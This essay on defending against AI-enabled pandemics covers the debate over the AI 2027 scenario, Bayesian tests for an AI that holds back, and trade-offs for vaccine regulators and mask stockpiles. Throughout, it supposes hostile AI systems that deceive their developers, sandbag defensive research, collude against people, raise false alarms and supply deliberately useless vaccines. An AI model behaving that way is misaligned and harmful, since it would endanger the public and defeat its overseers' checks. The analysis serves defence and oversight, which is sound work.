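Demski's comment was part of a debate in July 2025 about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In one of its endings, AI systems hide their real aims from the company that built them, win its trust and the government's, and kill almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people could defend themselves much better than the scenario depicts.

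Buterin accepts the scenario's fast timeline for the sake of argument, but objects that the leading AI gains extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If technology can cure ageing by 2029, he argues, it can also protect people from infection. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. That is true only near the top of the range, because the usual estimate is that a person with measles infects 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune.

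Buterin doesn't expect defenders to win completely, but he thinks a good chance of an attack partly failing would discourage an AI from trying it. He says defence can succeed only if the hostile AI doesn't control everyone's physical security, can't hack all the defences at once, and doesn't dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Demski objected that in this scenario all the defensive technology would come from AI, and that the best AIs would be working together. If particular defences hindered them, the AIs could "fail to produce them, or produce poor versions". Kokotajlo made the same objection to Buterin's idea of a wearable device that protects people from new infections. He expected the leading company to have bought, merged with or outcompeted its rivals by then, so only the hostile AIs and their offshoots would be left to build it.

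Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, doubted that the AIs could hold back without people noticing. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Davidson thought a company probably wouldn't make this effort, but he was still more optimistic than Kokotajlo.

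Kokotajlo replied that people could notice such a gap and still disagree about what it meant. For comparison, he said outside experts could list ten reforms to stop OpenAI from gaining unaccountable power, and quite possibly the company would be carrying out none of them. Some people would conclude that it had bad intentions, but too few to force a change. Lukas Finnveden answered that pressure from the government and most of civil society would have a substantial effect, and that a company's staff have at least that much influence over their own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose staff all distrusted the AI and wanted the defences, but he had been imagining one whose leaders trusted the AI.

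By the end, the dispute was more about whether the people in charge would already be suspicious than about technology. Davidson's test can also give them only weak evidence unless they repeat it. Suppose an honest AI misses the experts' best idea 30% of the time and a hostile one misses it 90% of the time. Starting from a 1% chance of hostility, one miss raises the probability to 3%, and five misses on unrelated tasks raise it to 71%. If the hostile AI is more careful and misses the best idea only 40% of the time, five misses raise the probability to only 4%, though an AI that rarely holds back also does less damage that way.

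The participants also disagreed about whether a trustworthy AI six months behind a hostile one could still defend against it. Kokotajlo feared it would lose. Davidson replied that building physical defences takes years, so a six-month lag should matter little. Kokotajlo agreed that defenders would have a better chance if AI progressed more slowly, and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario.

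### How a hostile designer can gain from delay

The hidden-harm calculations assume that a hostile designer wants approval. If Demski and Kokotajlo are right, the designer may prefer delay. An AI that wants many people to die in a pandemic can delay a working vaccine without putting anything harmful in one. It can offer a useless design, leave out its best ideas, or include small faults that force researchers to repeat a trial.

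An ordinary efficacy trial would usually catch a useless vaccine, but only after several months. The best protection is to have another candidate in trials at the same time. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI has deliberately supplied a useless vaccine, and that without a backup this would cause a two-month delay. At 53,000 deaths a month, the backup saves about 1,060 lives on average. Even if its trial cost $500 million, the backup would cost about $470,000 per life saved, far below the usual $10 million value of an American life. Vaccines also fail for innocent reasons much more than 1% of the time, so a backup would be worth having even if nobody suspected the AI.

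A hostile AI could also exploit the regulator's caution. If it helped review safety data, it could raise a false alarm about a good vaccine that people had designed. A month's delay would then cause 53,000 deaths, and refusal would cause 1 million. A regulator that stopped work at every suggestion of sabotage would give the AI an easy way to do harm. The regulator should ask for independent confirmation of an AI's warnings as well as its reassurances.

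This could be difficult if rival AIs accused one another. In the discussion on Kokotajlo's post, Finnveden expected several hostile AIs to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson thought one of them might expose the rest, since people could offer it a legally guaranteed reward. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, and thought they would probably be unable to judge which accusations were true once AIs were far more capable than people. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that any tool a superintelligent AI supplied for checking its own promises would be faulty in a way people couldn't detect. These predictions concern AIs well beyond human ability. An accusation from a less capable AI could be very useful if it points investigators to a specific fault, because they can check for the fault themselves.

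### The case for speed

Refusing help from AI could also cause enormous numbers of deaths, especially if an attacker is already using AI. Feldman and Feldman (2025), in *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, argue that governments can't rely on stopping dangerous designs in advance and should prepare to respond very quickly.

Biosecurity researchers hope to recognise dangerous designs by predicting whether two proteins will attach to each other. In a test on 13 well-known pairs of viral and human proteins, three programs that make such predictions missed between about 30% and 50% of the pairs. In a further test, they missed all four altered coronavirus proteins, although laboratory work had shown that each one attaches to human cells. Many of the 13 pairs had been in the programs' training data, so the programs would probably do worse on new pairs.

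Feldman and Feldman conclude that governments should use AI to design countermeasures on demand, with laboratories that can screen thousands of candidates and factories ready to make them. They want the FDA to set up fast approval routes before an emergency, so that officials already have the authority to act quickly when one begins. They also want it to grant conditional approvals while it monitors recipients, and to use trials that adapt as safety data arrive.

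The speed of some epidemics supports this. 80,000 Hours quotes Snyder-Beattie's figure that the omicron variant infected about 80% of people in China within six weeks, so even a vaccine ready in 100 days would have come far too late. In a pandemic like that, waiting can lose most of the vaccine's benefit. If D is 800,000 and V is 1 million, testing is worth the delay only if it has more than an 80% chance of revealing the harm. A hostile designer could easily keep the chance below that, which would leave the regulator to choose between immediate approval and refusal.

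But the proposal does not address the possibility that the AI designing the countermeasure is hostile. If prediction programs can't reliably recognise a harmful protein from an attacker, regulators can't rely on them to clear an AI-designed medicine either. Feldman and Feldman themselves say that only experiments can give definitive assurance of safety. Monitoring people after approval helps only if the harm appears early enough, and in few enough people, for officials to stop it, and a hostile designer would try to prevent that.

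Much of Feldman and Feldman's plan would still be useful. Laboratories and factories can test and produce human-designed vaccines as well as AI-designed ones. They also want the fast approval route to require meeting standards for cybersecurity and for records that outsiders can audit. A government could add independent checks of the designer to those requirements.

Ideally, regulators would do much of this checking before an outbreak. D is then close to zero, so a cheap test is worth running even if it has only a 1% chance of revealing hidden harm. Snyder-Beattie is pessimistic about preparing specific medicines in advance, because an attacker has too many pathogens to choose from. Regulators could still use the time between outbreaks to examine designers, manufacturing methods and any ingredients that many vaccines share.

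A broader argument for speed is that society should hurry to build superintelligent AI because it could protect people from engineered plagues. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* describes this argument, and its title gives one objection to it. Another objection is that the argument works only if the AI's aims match ours. If hurrying makes a hostile AI more likely, society may reduce the danger from plagues only by accepting a greater danger from the AI.

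### Options that need less trust

A regulator that has something else to offer can be more suspicious of an AI's vaccine. If another product or measure would avert 800,000 of the 1 million deaths, refusing the AI's vaccine would leave only the other 200,000 unprevented. Refusal is then better than approval when the probability of harm is above about 1%, rather than 4.8%.

The most direct alternative is for people to design the vaccine. Design took very little of the time needed to produce the COVID-19 vaccines, so doing it without an AI agent might add only days or weeks. A three-week delay would lead to 37,000 more deaths. If the human design works as well as the AI agent's, it is still the better choice whenever p is above about 0.2%. If it also saves 250,000 fewer people because it is less effective, it is better only when p is above 1.4%. A human team might fail to find any vaccine against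 an unfamiliar engineered pathogen.

Narrow design programs, which have no aims of their own, could still be used as long as people make the important choices and a suspect agent hasn't altered the software. Human teams aren't automatically trustworthy either. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie describes a large Soviet institute where most of the staff believed they were helping protect people from plague, while a small inner group used their results to develop weapons. A hostile AI might likewise work through honest scientists who didn't know its purpose.

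Masks and clean air require much less trust. A technician can measure how many particles a filter stops, and a person who becomes suspicious of a mask can take it off, which isn't possible with an injection. *The Four Pillars* recommends elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber masks with replaceable filters. A typical one stops at least 99% of particles, costs less than $50, lasts six months on the same filters and can be stored for more than ten years. If the respirators also filter exhaled air, two people wearing them reduce the particles passing between them by a factor of 10,000.

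The plan estimates that the United States could stockpile 30 million of these masks by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, but the plan's price range starts at about $20, so the estimate depends on manufacturers cutting their prices. Even at $50 each, the masks would cost $1.5 billion, which is small compared with the more than $10 billion the US government had committed to COVID-19 vaccines by October 2020.

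Masks can't protect people while they eat or sleep, so the plan also calls for cleaner air in buildings, using filters, ultraviolet light or disinfectant vapours. Some of these methods are less well proven than masks. According to *An AI4Chemist's Perspective on Biosecurity*, one such passive defence has inconsistent evidence of benefit and limited data on long-term safety, and few researchers have studied its large-scale use.

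These measures mainly protect people until a medicine is ready, but they also make careful testing much easier to justify. If masks and clean air prevented 80% of the deaths during the wait, D would fall from 53,000 to 10,600. A test would then be worth the delay if its chance of revealing the harm were above about 1%, instead of 5.3%. A regulator could run several checks that would each have been too slow before.

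Good physical defences might also make a deliberate pandemic less likely. Snyder-Beattie and Buterin both argue that an AI has less reason to attack if the attack will probably fail. If good defences lowered the chance of a pandemic under a hostile designer from 20% to 5%, a pandemic would raise the regulator's estimate of the probability that the designer is hostile from 1% to only about 5%, instead of 17%.

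Nobody has tested the whole plan. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he had not yet worn one of the masks for a full working week. He said the plan's two main weaknesses were human error and the possibility that an AI might combine a biological attack with cyberattacks or drones. Masks that people already have at home would still work after a cyberattack, but filtered buildings and vaccine factories need electricity.
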